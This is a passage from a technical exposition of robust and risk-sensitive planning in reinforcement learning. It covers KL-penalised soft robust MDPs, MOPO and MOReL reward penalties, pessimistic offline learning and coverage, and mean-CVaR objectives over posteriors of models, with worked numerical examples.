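The distribution p\* shifts probability towards states with low values. Substituting its definition into KL(p, p\*) and rearranging gives, for every p,

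Σ p(s′)V(s′) + KL(p, p₀)/β = −(1/β) log Z + KL(p, p\*)/β.

Only the last term on the right depends on p, and its minimum is zero, at p = p\*. The adversary therefore chooses p\*, and the penalised worst case is −(1/β) log Z, which is the entropic risk of the next state's value.

With β = 0.1, the backup example has Z = 0.5486 and a soft robust value of 6.00, compared with a nominal average of 6.8. The adversary moves probability from the best state to the worst and leaves the middle state's probability almost unchanged, giving 0.335, 0.300 and 0.365. The average under these probabilities is 5.15. The KL divergence is 0.085, so the penalty is 0.85, and adding it to the average gives the soft robust value of 6.00.

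| β | Soft robust value | Adversary's probabilities for 10, 6 and 0 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards 0 | 6.80 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 6.73 | 0.484, 0.302, 0.214 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | 6.00 | 0.335, 0.300, 0.365 | 0.085 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.000, 0.004, 0.996 | 1.58 |
| Towards infinity | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1.61 |

As β goes to zero, the penalty on any distortion grows without limit, and the agent maximises the ordinary expected return. As β goes to infinity, the penalty vanishes and the agent plans for the worst next state among those with positive nominal probability, because the KL divergence is infinite for any model that adds a new state. If the nominal model consists of observed frequencies, a disaster that never appears in the data has probability zero, and no value of β protects against it. The L1 ball allows the adversary to add such a state.

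The L1 adversary with radius 0.2 chose the probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which have a KL divergence of 0.032 from the nominal ones. Under this model, the gradual guarantee of the soft robust value is an average of at least 6.00 − 0.32 = 5.68, and the actual average is 5.8.

The entropic deduction also depends on how much the values differ. If the three values were 1, 0.6 and 0, an L1 ball of fixed radius would deduct a tenth as much as before. With β fixed at 0.1, the entropic deduction falls from 0.80 to 0.007, because it is roughly proportional to the variance when the differences are small. The adversary then barely distorts the transition probabilities. This makes β hard to interpret, since rescaling the rewards changes its effect.

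### Randomised policies and policy gradient

Researchers had already studied risk-sensitive MDPs based on Markov risk measures, which apply a risk measure afresh at every step. For a policy that picks one action in each state, this gives the same value as the definition above. The two differ when the policy π randomises:

- A Markov risk measure first mixes the next-state distributions of the actions and then measures the risk of the mixture, ρ( Σₐ π(a | s)P(s, a), V ).
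- Zhang and colleagues measure the risk of each action separately and then average the results, Σₐ π(a | s) ρ(P(s, a), V).

Risk includes the agent's random choice of action in the first case, but only the environment's randomness in the second. For CVaR and entropic risk, some optimal policy under a Markov risk measure is deterministic, so the optimal values are the same in both cases. They can differ for measures under which randomising is sometimes better, such as those based on the semideviation, which counts only deviations on the bad side of the mean.

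The distinction matters for policy gradient methods, which improve a policy by repeatedly adjusting its action probabilities in the direction that raises its value fastest. The ordinary expected return has a property called gradient domination, which means that the gap between a policy's value and the best possible value is at most a constant times the improvement that the gradient predicts. If the gradient predicts no improvement, the policy must be optimal, so the method cannot get stuck at a poor one.

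Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk* that Markov risk measures lack this property. In their example, one option costs 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing, and the other always costs 0.5. The agent tries to minimise the average of the worst 10% of its costs, so it should always take the second option. But if it takes the first with a probability above one eighth, the worst 10% of the mixed costs are all 1s. Small changes in the policy then leave the average unchanged, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. Measuring the risk of each option separately gives 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. A policy that takes the first with probability θ then scores 0.5 + 0.5θ, so gradient descent moves towards the second option from every starting point.

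Huang and colleagues also trained agents on a grid where the shortest path runs beside a cliff. When every move always succeeded, the shortest path was optimal at every level of CVaR, but an agent trained with CVaR at 25% learned a longer path. This is probably because a half-trained policy still moves at random, and a Markov risk measure includes its chance of stepping off the cliff.

Zhang and colleagues prove gradient domination by fixing the adversary's worst model for the current policy. The optimal policy's soft robust value is at most its value under this model, penalties included, because its own worst case is at least as bad. The gap in value between the optimal and current policies is therefore no larger than in an ordinary MDP with that model, where gradient domination is already known to hold. So policy gradient with exact gradients reaches the optimum if every policy visits every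 state with some minimum frequency under the adversary's model.

Their bound on the number of steps is very loose. For γ = 0.9, three actions and 14 states, it exceeds a trillion steps for an accuracy of 0.1, even with rewards between 0 and 1. In simulations on a ring of 14 states, the method found the optimal policy in 67 to 234 steps. The agent could stay or move one place, but it could land one place to either side of its target. When each miss had probability 0.01, an agent with β = 0.1 settled at the state with the highest reward, whose neighbours had low rewards. With β = 1 it settled in a safer part of the ring, and when the probability rose to 0.15 it chose the safest part.

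The formulation gains this convergence by ignoring the risk that comes from the agent's own random choices. For example, an agent that tosses a coin between a safe action and a disastrous one gets the average of their two scores. This does no harm if the final policy is deterministic, but the value of a randomised policy no longer measures the risk of the agent's actual return.

### Learning from a fixed dataset: robust fitted-Z iteration

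The exact gradient requires trajectories from the adversary's model, while a dataset contains only transitions from the real environment. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a different method for offline learning with the KL penalty. It works with Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) − (γ/β) log E[ exp(−β maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)) ].

The logarithm makes this hard to learn from data. Standard methods replace the expectation with the single next state observed in each transition and fit a function to the results. With only one next state, the logarithm cancels the exponential, leaving r(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). Averaging this over many transitions gives the ordinary value, without the aversion to risk.

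Robust fitted-Z iteration (RFZI) avoids the problem by learning the expectation inside the logarithm, Z(s, a) = E[ exp(−β maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)) ]. This is an average, so least-squares regression can estimate it. The algorithm starts with Z = 1 everywhere and repeats two steps:

1. For each transition in the dataset, use the current Z to compute the target exp(−β maxₐ′ [ r(s′, a′) − (γ/β) log Z(s′, a′) ]).
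2. Fit a new function Z(s, a), such as a neural network, to these targets.

The final policy takes the action with the highest r(s, a) − (γ/β) log Z(s, a). The algorithm does not need to estimate a transition model or search for the worst one.

Zhang and colleagues bound the gap between the resulting policy and the best one. Apart from error terms for stopping after finitely many iterations and for imperfect fit, the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of transitions. The bound assumes that the functions available for Z can closely represent the result of each update and that their values lie between exp(−β/(1 − γ)) and 1. It also assumes that the data cover every state-action pair that any policy could reach, under the nominal model or a moderately distorted one, and that no pair is more than C times as likely under such a policy as in the data.

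The coverage assumption is the hardest to accept. Pessimism is most useful when a dataset hardly covers some actions, but C is then very large or infinite, so the bound guarantees little. In ordinary offline learning, pessimistic algorithms need the data to cover only one good policy. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the coverage assumption could be weakened in a similar way here.

The bound also contains the factor exp(β/(1 − γ))/β, which is smallest at β = 1 − γ. The number of transitions needed grows with the square of this factor. With γ = 0.9, raising β from 0.1 to 1 multiplies that number by about 650,000. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether their proof causes this exponential growth, but they cite a related result by Fei and colleagues (2020) that suggests it is unavoidable. An earlier algorithm by Panaganti and colleagues, for hard ambiguity sets, lacks this factor but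 must learn a second function to find the worst case.

On a ring of 100 states, RFZI came close to the optimal policy and withstood changes to the model better than a risk-neutral policy did. Its two steps are simple, but the method is not yet easy to use. Training took about five hours on an A100 GPU, became less stable as β grew, and required careful tuning.

### Earlier links between robustness and risk sensitivity

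Economists and control theorists knew versions of this equivalence well before 2023. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) studied a decision maker who fears that a continuous-time model is slightly wrong. An adversary shifts the model's drift, its average direction of movement, by an amount proportional to h and incurs a penalty of θh²/2. If the state has volatility σ and the value changes with the state at rate V′, the shift changes the value at rate σhV′. The adversary's best choice is h = −σV′/θ, which lowers the value at a net rate of (σV′)²/(2θ). The equation for a risk-sensitive decision maker who trusts the model contains the same deduction, with 1/θ corresponding to β. The adversary can alter the drift but not the volatility, just as the KL penalty above rules out some changes.

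Hansen and colleagues also relate the penalty to a hard limit on the divergence. In the backup example, the adversary's model at β = 0.1 is also the worst model in a KL ball of radius 0.085, which gives a robust average of 5.15. For a single decision, each penalty matches some radius. In a sequential problem, the matching radius changes with the state, because the adversary chooses a larger divergence where more is at stake. A soft robust planner with a single β therefore behaves like a robust planner whose ambiguity sets are larger at critical states.

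*Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) proves the equivalence for MDPs with a fixed number of periods and no discounting. Minimising the expected exponential of the total cost, E[exp(βC)], gives the same policy as minimising the worst-case expected cost with a KL penalty at each step. (The printed formulas multiply the divergence by the risk parameter, but the identity requires dividing by it.) The paper also proves that applying CVaR at every step is equivalent to a robust MDP in which no transition probability may exceed 1/α times its nominal value.

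The result for exponential costs does not carry over to discounted returns. An agent that applies entropic risk to its whole discounted return has an effective risk parameter of βγᵗ at step t, because later rewards are discounted more. It becomes almost risk-neutral over time, and its best action may depend on the time step. Zhang and colleagues' agent uses the same β at every step, so it can act optimally with a stationary policy.

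Applying CVaR to the whole return gives another adversary. In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) showed that this CVaR equals the expected outcome under the worst modelling errors within a fixed budget. As Grand-Clément's version makes explicit, the adversary can make any complete trajectory at most 1/α times as likely as under the nominal model. Doubling one transition probability therefore limits how much the adversary can increase later ones, so the set of models is not rectangular. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by applying a separate penalty at each step. Their contribution was to prove the equivalence for convex risk measures in general, with discounting and a penalty that does not depend on the policy.

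### Choosing β without a posterior

The soft robust objective contains a nominal model and a penalty, but no posterior or other measure of the amount of data. For a given β, the deduction is therefore the same after ten tries as after a thousand with the same success rate. The deduction can even apply only to the better-tested action. Suppose one action at Start has succeeded in its only try and another in 700 of 1,000, and the planner uses these frequencies as its nominal probabilities, with the KL penalty and β = 1. The value of the second action falls from 3.32 to 2.77. The first keeps its full value of 4.74, because its nominal outcome is certain and the adversary cannot change it.

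The theorem allows a different risk measure for each state and action, so a designer may make β larger where data are scarce, but it gives no rule for choosing β. Hansen and colleagues describe one approach: guard only against models that would be hard to distinguish from the nominal one with the available data. In the backup example at β = 0.1, if the adversary's model were true, ten observations would typically favour it over the nominal model by a factor of only about 2. A hundred observations would favour it by a factor of about 5,000, so a planner with that much data has little reason to guard against it. To keep this factor constant as the number of observations n grows, β would have to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

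Economists can also infer the penalty from asset prices, as QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* notes, but there is no comparable market for a hospital's treatment plans. A third option is to put the unknown parameters into the model. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, start with a joint distribution over a future observation and an unknown parameter, and split the divergence into a part for each. This split is impossible in a soft robust MDP because it has no distribution over the parameter, unlike soft-robust objectives in the posterior sense, such as the one in *RASR* (2022).

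## Reward penalties for model uncertainty

Unlike a single β, a reward penalty can make the deduction depend on how much data there is. The planner chooses a measure u(s, a) of how doubtful the nominal model is about action a in state s, replaces the reward with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

and solves the result as an ordinary MDP. The coefficient λ sets the price of a unit of uncertainty. There is no adversary to simulate, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can do the planning. This helps explain why most cautious offline methods that plan with neural network models use some version of it.

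### A lower bound on the true return

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, justify the penalty by comparing a policy's return in the nominal model, P₀, with its return in the true model, P. Let V be the policy's true value function. The nominal model's error at a state-action pair, measured in value, is

G(s, a) = Σ P₀(s′ | s, a)V(s′) − Σ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′).

Imagine an agent that spends its first j steps in the nominal model and all later steps in the real environment. Raising j by one switches a single transition from real to modelled, which changes the expected return by γʲ⁺¹ times the average of G at the pair the agent has reached. At j = 0 the agent earns the true return, and as j grows its return approaches the one in the nominal model. Adding up the changes gives

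R(π, P₀) − R(π, P) = γ E[ Σ γᵗ G(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the states follow the nominal model.

The planner cannot compute G, which depends on the true model. But if λu(s, a) is at least γ|G(s, a)| for every state-action pair, the penalty removes at least as much return as the model's error could have added. The penalised return of any policy is then a lower bound on its true return, and the planner maximises this bound.

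One way to find such a penalty is to bound the values. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, every value has absolute value at most 1/(1 − γ), so |G(s, a)| is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the L1 distance between P₀(s, a) and P(s, a). It is then enough for u to be an upper bound on this distance and to set λ = γ/(1 − γ).

The same argument bounds the return lost to caution. The nominal model may underestimate a policy's return by up to λu at each step, and the penalty subtracts another λu. The planner's true return is therefore below that of any other policy by at most 2λ times the other policy's expected discounted sum of u in the nominal model. This sum should be small for the policy that collected the data, so the planner should do about as well as that policy or better.

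In the three-state example, Good is always worth 1 more than Bad, so an error in q produces an equal error in value, and λ = 0.9 is enough if u bounds the error in q. For the action that succeeded in 700 of 1,000 tries, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the observed frequency by 0.043 at 95% confidence. For the action that succeeded in its only try, it leaves every q between 0 and 1 possible. The penalised values are 3.11 and 0, respectively, so the planner takes the well-tested action, whereas the soft robust planner with β = 1 took the one tried only once.

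The general recipe deducts 20 times as much, because it sets λ = 9 and uses the L1 distance, which is twice the error in q. The second action's guaranteed return drops to −0.75, which is worthless as a guarantee because no policy in this example can earn less than 0. The second action still ranks far above the first, whose guaranteed return is −90.

### MOPO and MOReL

Two methods from May 2020 brought this idea to neural network models. Yu and colleagues' MOPO trains an ensemble in which each network predicts a normal distribution for the next state and reward. It sets u to the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts. The agent then learns from imagined rollouts, typically one to five steps long, that start from states in the dataset and carry penalised rewards. Earlier offline methods mostly kept the policy close to the recorded behaviour, but MOPO lets it leave the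 data where the reward justifies the penalty. For example, MOPO used recordings of a simulated cheetah running to learn a policy that makes the cheetah jump.

The lower bound motivates this algorithm but does not apply to it, because u has no theoretical guarantee, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. They leave the user to choose λ, which should be larger if u underestimates the error and smaller if u overestimates it. λ is also tuned in most later methods. This is awkward in offline learning, because a fixed dataset is supposed to make it unnecessary to test several values in the real environment.

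No choice of λ helps if u is zero where the model is wrong. If every network predicts with full confidence that an untried action at Start leads to Good, the penalised value of that action is 4.74 for any λ. Maximising r − λu also favours state-action pairs whose uncertainty is understated, so the optimizer's curse reappears in the estimate of u.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. It calls a state-action pair known if the total variation distance (half the L1 distance) between the nominal and true distributions is guaranteed to be at most α. Taking an action in an unknown pair sends the agent to an absorbing state, HALT, where it receives a reward of −κ in every period. In practice, a pair counts as unknown when the ensemble's predictions for it disagree by more than a threshold.

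With κ equal to the largest possible reward R_max, the agent's loss relative to the optimal policy is at most

(2R_max / (1 − γ)) · E[γᵀ]

plus terms for imperfect planning and for errors in the starting distribution and in the known region. Here T is the time at which the optimal policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, returns lie between −10 and 10. If the optimal policy needs an unknown action at once, the bound is 20 and guarantees nothing. If it first needs one after 20 steps, the bound is 2.4, and after 50 steps it is 0.1. With more data, the starting distribution and the known region become accurate, and this term decides how good the policy can be. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

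Unlike MOReL's agent, MOPO's agent can cross a region of model uncertainty to reach a large reward if the reward exceeds the penalties on the way. But MOReL never relies on estimated values beyond an unknown state-action pair, and Ni and colleagues say this is why it can use imagined rollouts of up to 500 steps even when the model's errors compound.

### Lower confidence bounds and partial coverage

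*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares MOPO's penalty to the negative bonuses of VI-LCB, a method that plans with lower confidence bounds, which are numbers that the true value exceeds with high probability. The theory of such methods is now well developed and shows the benefits of pessimism.

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain the gain with a single decision. Let R(a) be the true average reward of action a and R⁻(a) its lower confidence bound. Let â be the action with the highest bound and a\* the action that is truly best. If all the bounds hold, then

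R(â) ≥ R⁻(â) ≥ R⁻(a\*),

so the loss R(a\*) − R(â) is at most R(a\*) − R⁻(a\*). It depends only on how well the data measure the best action. An agent that picks the highest estimate may instead suffer from the largest error among all the actions. If the data say little about a\*, any other well-measured action can take its place in the argument, and the agent is sure to do nearly as well as that one.

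Pessimistic value iteration, or PEVI, extends this to MDPs. At each backup it estimates the value of every state-action pair by regression and subtracts b(s, a), a bound on the regression's error at that pair. If a backup starts from underestimates, it also produces underestimates, so by induction the final estimate is a lower bound. The resulting policy's loss relative to any other policy is at most twice the discounted sum of b along that other policy's path. This resembles MOPO's guarantee, except that the path here is in the real environment. With finitely many states and actions, b(s, a) is roughly proportional to 1/√N(s, a).

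For an agent without pessimism, Jiang and Xie bound the loss by a multiple of √(C/n), where n is the number of transitions in the data. Much as in the bound for RFZI, C is the largest ratio between how often any policy under consideration visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain it. Keeping C small therefore requires the data to cover every such policy. This condition is called all-policy coverage, and it can be impractical to meet. If an agent makes 20 successive choices between two actions and every sequence leads to a different state, there are about a million paths, and for any dataset at least one of them has a C of a million or more. With pessimism, C is computed only for the policy we want to match, so the data need only single-policy coverage. A dataset that follows one good path half the time has C = 2 for that path, even if it misses many of the others.

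*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes single-policy coverage as arguably the weakest assumption that allows accurate learning of the optimal value. But pessimism cannot replace missing data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) notes that consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions if C is infinite, which happens when the data never contain an action that the target policy takes. Steier advises estimating coverage first and holding back a policy when coverage is poor.

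All of this depends on having a penalty b(s, a) that is valid at every state-action pair. Linear regression provides one. For neural networks, a common substitute is to apply the linear formula to the features in the last layer, but Jiang and Xie point out that the guarantee then no longer holds.

They also describe a method that is pessimistic about whole models and needs no separate bound for each state-action pair. It keeps all the models that fit the data almost as well as the best one and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return among them. This is a robust MDP. Because the method measures each model's fit across all pairs together, the ambiguity set is generally not rectangular, which can make the policy less conservative but harder to compute.

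### The variance penalty inside soft robustness

Soft robust planning with a KL penalty also leads to a reward penalty when β is small. For a random quantity X,

log E[exp(tX)] = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + …,

where κ₁ is the mean, κ₂ the variance and κ₃ the third cumulant, the average cubed deviation from the mean. Setting t = −β and multiplying by −1/β turns the left-hand side into the entropic risk:

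−(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)] = E[X] − (β/2)Var(X) + (β²/6)κ₃ − …

The multiplication lowers each power of β by one, so the first term after the variance is of order β². (Ni and colleagues print the remainder as order β³, which is its order before the multiplication.)

In the backup example, where the next states are worth 10, 6 and 0, the mean is 6.8 and the variance is 14.56. At β = 0.1 the variance term lowers the mean to 6.07, compared with an exact entropic risk of 6.00. The third cumulant is negative (−46.7) because the worst state is much further from the mean than the best one, and including its term gives 5.99. The approximation fails at β = 1, where the mean minus half the variance is −0.48, which is below the value of every next state, while the exact entropic risk is 1.61.

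Substituting the approximation into the soft robust Bellman equation gives

Q(s, a) ≈ r(s, a) − (γβ/2)Var(V(s′)) + γE[V(s′)].

This is a reward penalty in which u is the variance of the next state's value and λ = γβ/2. By the equivalence theorem, an agent with this penalty is also approximately risk-sensitive.

The variance in this formula, however, comes from the nominal model and is entirely aleatory, whereas a reward penalty should depend on epistemic uncertainty. To connect the two, Ni and colleagues replace the nominal model with an ensemble. The variance across all the ensemble's predictions is the average variance within each model plus the variance between the models' averages, and the second part is epistemic. Ni and colleagues treat the ensemble variance as a practical surrogate for the penalty.

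Total variance can be a poor surrogate for model uncertainty. For the Dirichlet posterior with parameters 50, 30 and 20, the total variance in the backup example is 14.56, but the epistemic part, which comes from uncertainty about the probabilities, is only 0.14. With a hundred times as much data and the same frequencies, the epistemic part falls to about 0.0015 while the total stays at 14.56. A penalty on the total would therefore hardly distinguish a well-tested action from a poorly tested one. MOPO's penalty has a similar weakness because it is based on the spread that each network predicts, not on the disagreement between networks. Such a penalty can still work if the networks predict a wider spread where data are scarce, but the derivation does not ensure that they do.

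### Penalties as robustness to unknown rewards

The connection to robust MDPs is exact when the doubt concerns rewards. Consider methods that learn values directly from the data without a model. Many of them update the value of a recorded transition by

Q(s, a) ← r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs only over actions a′ that the dataset contains in state s′. Ni and colleagues prove that if this procedure converges, it solves a robust MDP. Every model in the ambiguity set matches the observed frequencies for pairs in the data. Any other action leads to an absorbing state, and rewards from that action onwards may follow any distribution between −r_max and r_max. In the worst case, the agent receives the minimum reward forever, for a total of −r_max/(1 − γ). No recorded action can be worth less, so restricting the maximum to recorded actions does not change it.

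The result covers the backups behind several algorithms, including BCQ, BEAR and IQL. The ambiguity set is close to MOReL's construction, with "unseen" in place of "unknown". This difference matters when data are scarce, because these methods are extremely cautious about untried actions but treat an action tried once as fully known. At Start, the action with one success in one try keeps its value of 4.74, while an untried action is worth −10 if rewards could be as low as −1.

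A fixed penalty λu(s, a) is also a form of robust planning. It gives the worst case when the transition model is known and each reward may fall short of its estimate by up to λu(s, a), independently of the others. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove a more general result. Let the reward errors in state s, one for each action, form a vector e that may lie anywhere in a set ℛ(s). The most that they can take from the policy's average reward in that state is

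Ω(π) = max over e ∈ ℛ(s) of −Σ π(a | s)e(a).

The policy's robust value is therefore its ordinary value with Ω(π) subtracted from the reward in each state. Researchers call such a function of the action probabilities a regulariser. They had long used regularisers to stabilise learning or keep a policy exploring, and the theorem gives one reason why the resulting policies are often also robust.

The shape of the uncertainty set determines the regulariser. If the errors vary independently, the regulariser is the ordinary penalty averaged over the policy's actions. If they are instead limited jointly, so that the vector e has a Euclidean length of at most ρ, the regulariser is ρ times the length of the vector of action probabilities, which is smaller for a policy that mixes its actions. Suppose two actions have estimated rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, and ρ = 0.5. Always choosing the first guarantees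 an expected reward of 0.5, while tossing a fair coin guarantees 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. Randomising helps for the same reason as in an s-rectangular MDP.

Regularising the policy in this way protects only against errors in the rewards. If the transitions are uncertain too, the regulariser must also depend on the value function. For a small L1 ball, for example, the deduction is the radius times half the gap in value between the best and worst next states, which varies across state-action pairs. When the deduction has an explicit formula like this one, a planner can subtract it directly instead of solving a separate worst-case problem at every backup. Derman, Geist and Mannor use this to plan in robust MDPs with about as much computation as ordinary MDPs require.

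### Penalties that follow the value function

A constant λ ignores the gap in value, so it also penalizes uncertainty that doesn't affect the value estimate. If the three next states in the backup example were all worth 6.8, no error in their probabilities could change the average, yet a penalty on the L1 distance would be as large as before. In *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise object that common penalties rely on disagreement about the next state, which may not match the overestimation of value that misleads the agent.

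Several newer methods therefore measure uncertainty in units of value. MOBILE, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses Bellman inconsistency. It backs up the same state-action pair with each model in the ensemble, and the penalty depends on how much the results differ. The table compares this kind of measure with two others in the backup example, using the Dirichlet posterior in place of an ensemble.

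| Measure of uncertainty | 100 observations | 10,000 observations | 100 observations, next states all worth 6.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 radius at 95% confidence | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Total variance of the next state's value | 14.56 | 14.56 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the average next value across models | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0 |

Only the last measure both shrinks as data accumulate and vanishes when the doubt is harmless.

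Fang and colleagues use a similar measure. They draw several next states from each model, average the estimated values of those states within each model, and penalise the standard deviation of these averages across models. The averaging removes much of the aleatory spread. They also end an imagined rollout when even the most plausible next state has a low likelihood under the model, which combines a penalty like MOPO's with a cut-off like MOReL's. *VIPO* (2025) adds a term to the model's training objective that makes the values the model implies agree with those in the data.

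These penalties rely on the value function that the agent is still learning, so they can miss a dangerous transition if the agent has misjudged the states that follow.

### The edge-of-reach problem

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, which left no model error to penalise. Methods that rely on reward penalties then failed completely in most environments. If the penalties work by correcting for model error, these methods should have done well without them.

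The cause is the short rollouts, which start from states in the dataset and stop after a few steps, so some states can occur only at the final step. The algorithm uses the estimated values of these edge-of-reach states to update the estimates for earlier states, but it never updates the estimates for the edge-of-reach states themselves. If the value network overestimates one of them, no update corrects the error. The error spreads to the value estimates of earlier states, and the policy learns to move toward the overestimated state.

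Ni and colleagues show that a rollout of H steps multiplies such an error by γᴴ at the starting state. With γ = 0.99, 95% of the error remains after five steps but only 0.7% after 500, so they use long rollouts. Sims and colleagues instead keep the rollouts short and use an ensemble of value networks to make the value estimates pessimistic.

Given this finding, the uncertainty penalties in earlier successful methods probably also held down overrated values at the edge of the rollouts. This overrating arises from the training procedure and would exist even if the model were perfect. The lower-bound argument does not cover it, because the argument holds only if the planner solves the penalised problem exactly. A λ tuned for performance may compensate for both model error and this overrating, so a large λ need not mean that the model deserves much distrust.

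## Mean and tail risk over a posterior of models

A reward penalty subtracts from the reward at every uncertain step. Over a long plan these deductions add up, even though errors at different steps may partly cancel. A Bayesian planner can avoid this by computing the expected total return R(π, P) of a policy π under each model P in the posterior, then scoring π by the distribution of those returns.

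### Percentile optimisation

The most common score is a quantile. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, look for the policy with the highest return y that it reaches with a required posterior probability:

max over π and y of y, subject to Prob( R(π, P) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − α.

With α = 5%, the policy's expected return is at least y with 95% posterior probability, so the objective is the value at risk of the expected return.

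The problem is easy when only the rewards are uncertain and their posterior is normal. The return is then also normal, because it is a weighted sum of rewards. The weights u are the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. With mean rewards r̄ and covariance Σ, the 5% quantile is u·r̄ − 1.645√(uᵀΣu), which standard solvers can maximise. Uncertain transitions make the problem NP-hard in general. For Dirichlet posteriors, the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes Delage and Mannor's approximation, which maximises an estimate of the mean return instead. The resulting policy falls short of the best percentile by an amount of order 1/√(αN), where N is the number of observations of the least-tested state-action pair. The approximation works because the mean of a narrow posterior is close to its quantiles. It is least reliable when data are scarce,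 because the posterior is then wide.

Lobo and colleagues fault the percentile criterion for ignoring the mean. In the example with ten equally probable models, a policy returns 10 under eight of them, 5 under one and 0 under the last, so the 25% quantile is 10. It would still be 10 if the return rose from 10 to 30 under seven of the models. They also fault the criterion for ignoring how bad the returns below the quantile are, as any value at risk does.

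The third fault is that the criterion is not convex, so it is hard to optimise and can penalise hedging. Suppose one policy returns 0 under models 1 and 2, another returns 0 under models 3 and 4, and both return 10 under all other models. Each has a 25% quantile of 10. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between them has an expected return of 5 under models 1 to 4, so its 25% quantile drops to 5. CVaR at 25% reverses the ranking, with 2 for each policy and 5 for the coin toss.

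Planners usually approximate the percentile criterion with a robust MDP built on a credible region, but that region tends to be too large. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) avoids the region by taking the value at risk of the next state's average value at each backup. This approximation is less conservative, but the percentile criterion still does not account for the mean or the size of the worst losses.

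### The mean-CVaR objective

The soft-robust objective of Lobo and colleagues addresses all three faults:

(1 − λ) · E[ R(π, P) ] + λ · CVaR_α[ R(π, P) ].

Here α sets the size of the tail and λ sets its weight. In the ten-model example, the mean is 8.5 and the CVaR at 25% is 4, so λ = 0.5 gives a score of 6.25.

This score is also a worst case, but over posteriors instead of models. Let f(P) be the posterior probability of model P. An adversary may replace f with any distribution ξ that satisfies

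(1 − λ) f(P) ≤ ξ(P) ≤ (1 − λ + λ/α) f(P)

for every model, and the lowest mean return it can achieve equals the soft-robust score. The two limits come from mixing a distribution in CVaR's risk envelope with f, in proportions λ and 1 − λ.

In the ten-model example with λ = 0.5 and α = 25%, each model's weight may lie between 0.05 and 0.25. The adversary puts 0.25 on the model with return 0 and 0.25 on the one with return 5, and spreads the remaining 0.5 over the others. The weighted mean return is then 1.25 + 5 = 6.25, as before. An adversary in a robust MDP could put all the weight on the worst model, but here the lower limit keeps every model in the score, so the posterior mean still matters.

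### One fixed model or a new one at every step

The objective assumes that one unknown model holds throughout. Suppose an agent faces two doors, one of which is permanently locked, and each is equally likely to be the locked one. In every period the agent tries a door. When it gets through, it earns 1 and the episode ends. The discount factor is 0.9.

Under the posterior-average model, each door opens with probability one half at every try. The tries are then independent, as if someone secretly reassigned the lock each time, and every policy has the same value of 0.5/(1 − 0.45) = 0.91. With a fixed lock, the choice of policy matters:

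| Policy | Return if the left door is open | Return if the right door is open | Mean over the posterior | Return in the average model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always try the left door | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Toss a coin at every try | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Try the left door, then the right | 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The coin toss beats any fixed choice of door even though the agent is risk-neutral. Lobo and colleagues note that there may be no stationary deterministic policy that is optimal for their objective, and that policies with memory can do better still. The policy in the last row does better because a failed try reveals which door is locked. Agents that update the posterior as they act, and plan for such discoveries, need a different formulation.

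Derman and colleagues (2018) define their objective as an average over models but calculate it from the average model. The two are equal in the resampled case, where a new model applies at every step. They are also equal in the static case if the agent never returns to a state and the errors in different states are independent. Lobo and colleagues point to a similar condition in 2012 work by Xu and Mannor, who proved that optimising a coherent risk measure over models is equivalent to solving a robust MDP if the agent visits each state at most once. The 2010 version of that work, *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the uncertainty by nested sets of models, each with its own confidence level.

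The average model can also underestimate returns. Suppose a machine earns 1 per period until it breaks, and survives each period with an unknown probability q. Its value is 1/(1 − 0.9q). With a flat prior and no data, this value averages 2.56 over q, but at the average q it is only 1.82. The average over q is higher because a machine that turns out to be reliable keeps earning for a long time. After six survivals in ten trials, the figures are 2.27 and 2.11. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* gives a correction by Mannor and coauthors that adds a term based on the posterior covariance to the average model's value. Here it raises 2.11 to 2.25.

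The right assumption depends on the system. The static assumption may suit a patient's response to a drug but not customer demand, which can change from week to week.

### Why the posterior mean removes expected disappointment

The static objective has an advantage when the planner reports what it expects to earn. Lobo and colleagues define the post-decision surprise as

R(π̂, P\*) − ρ̂,

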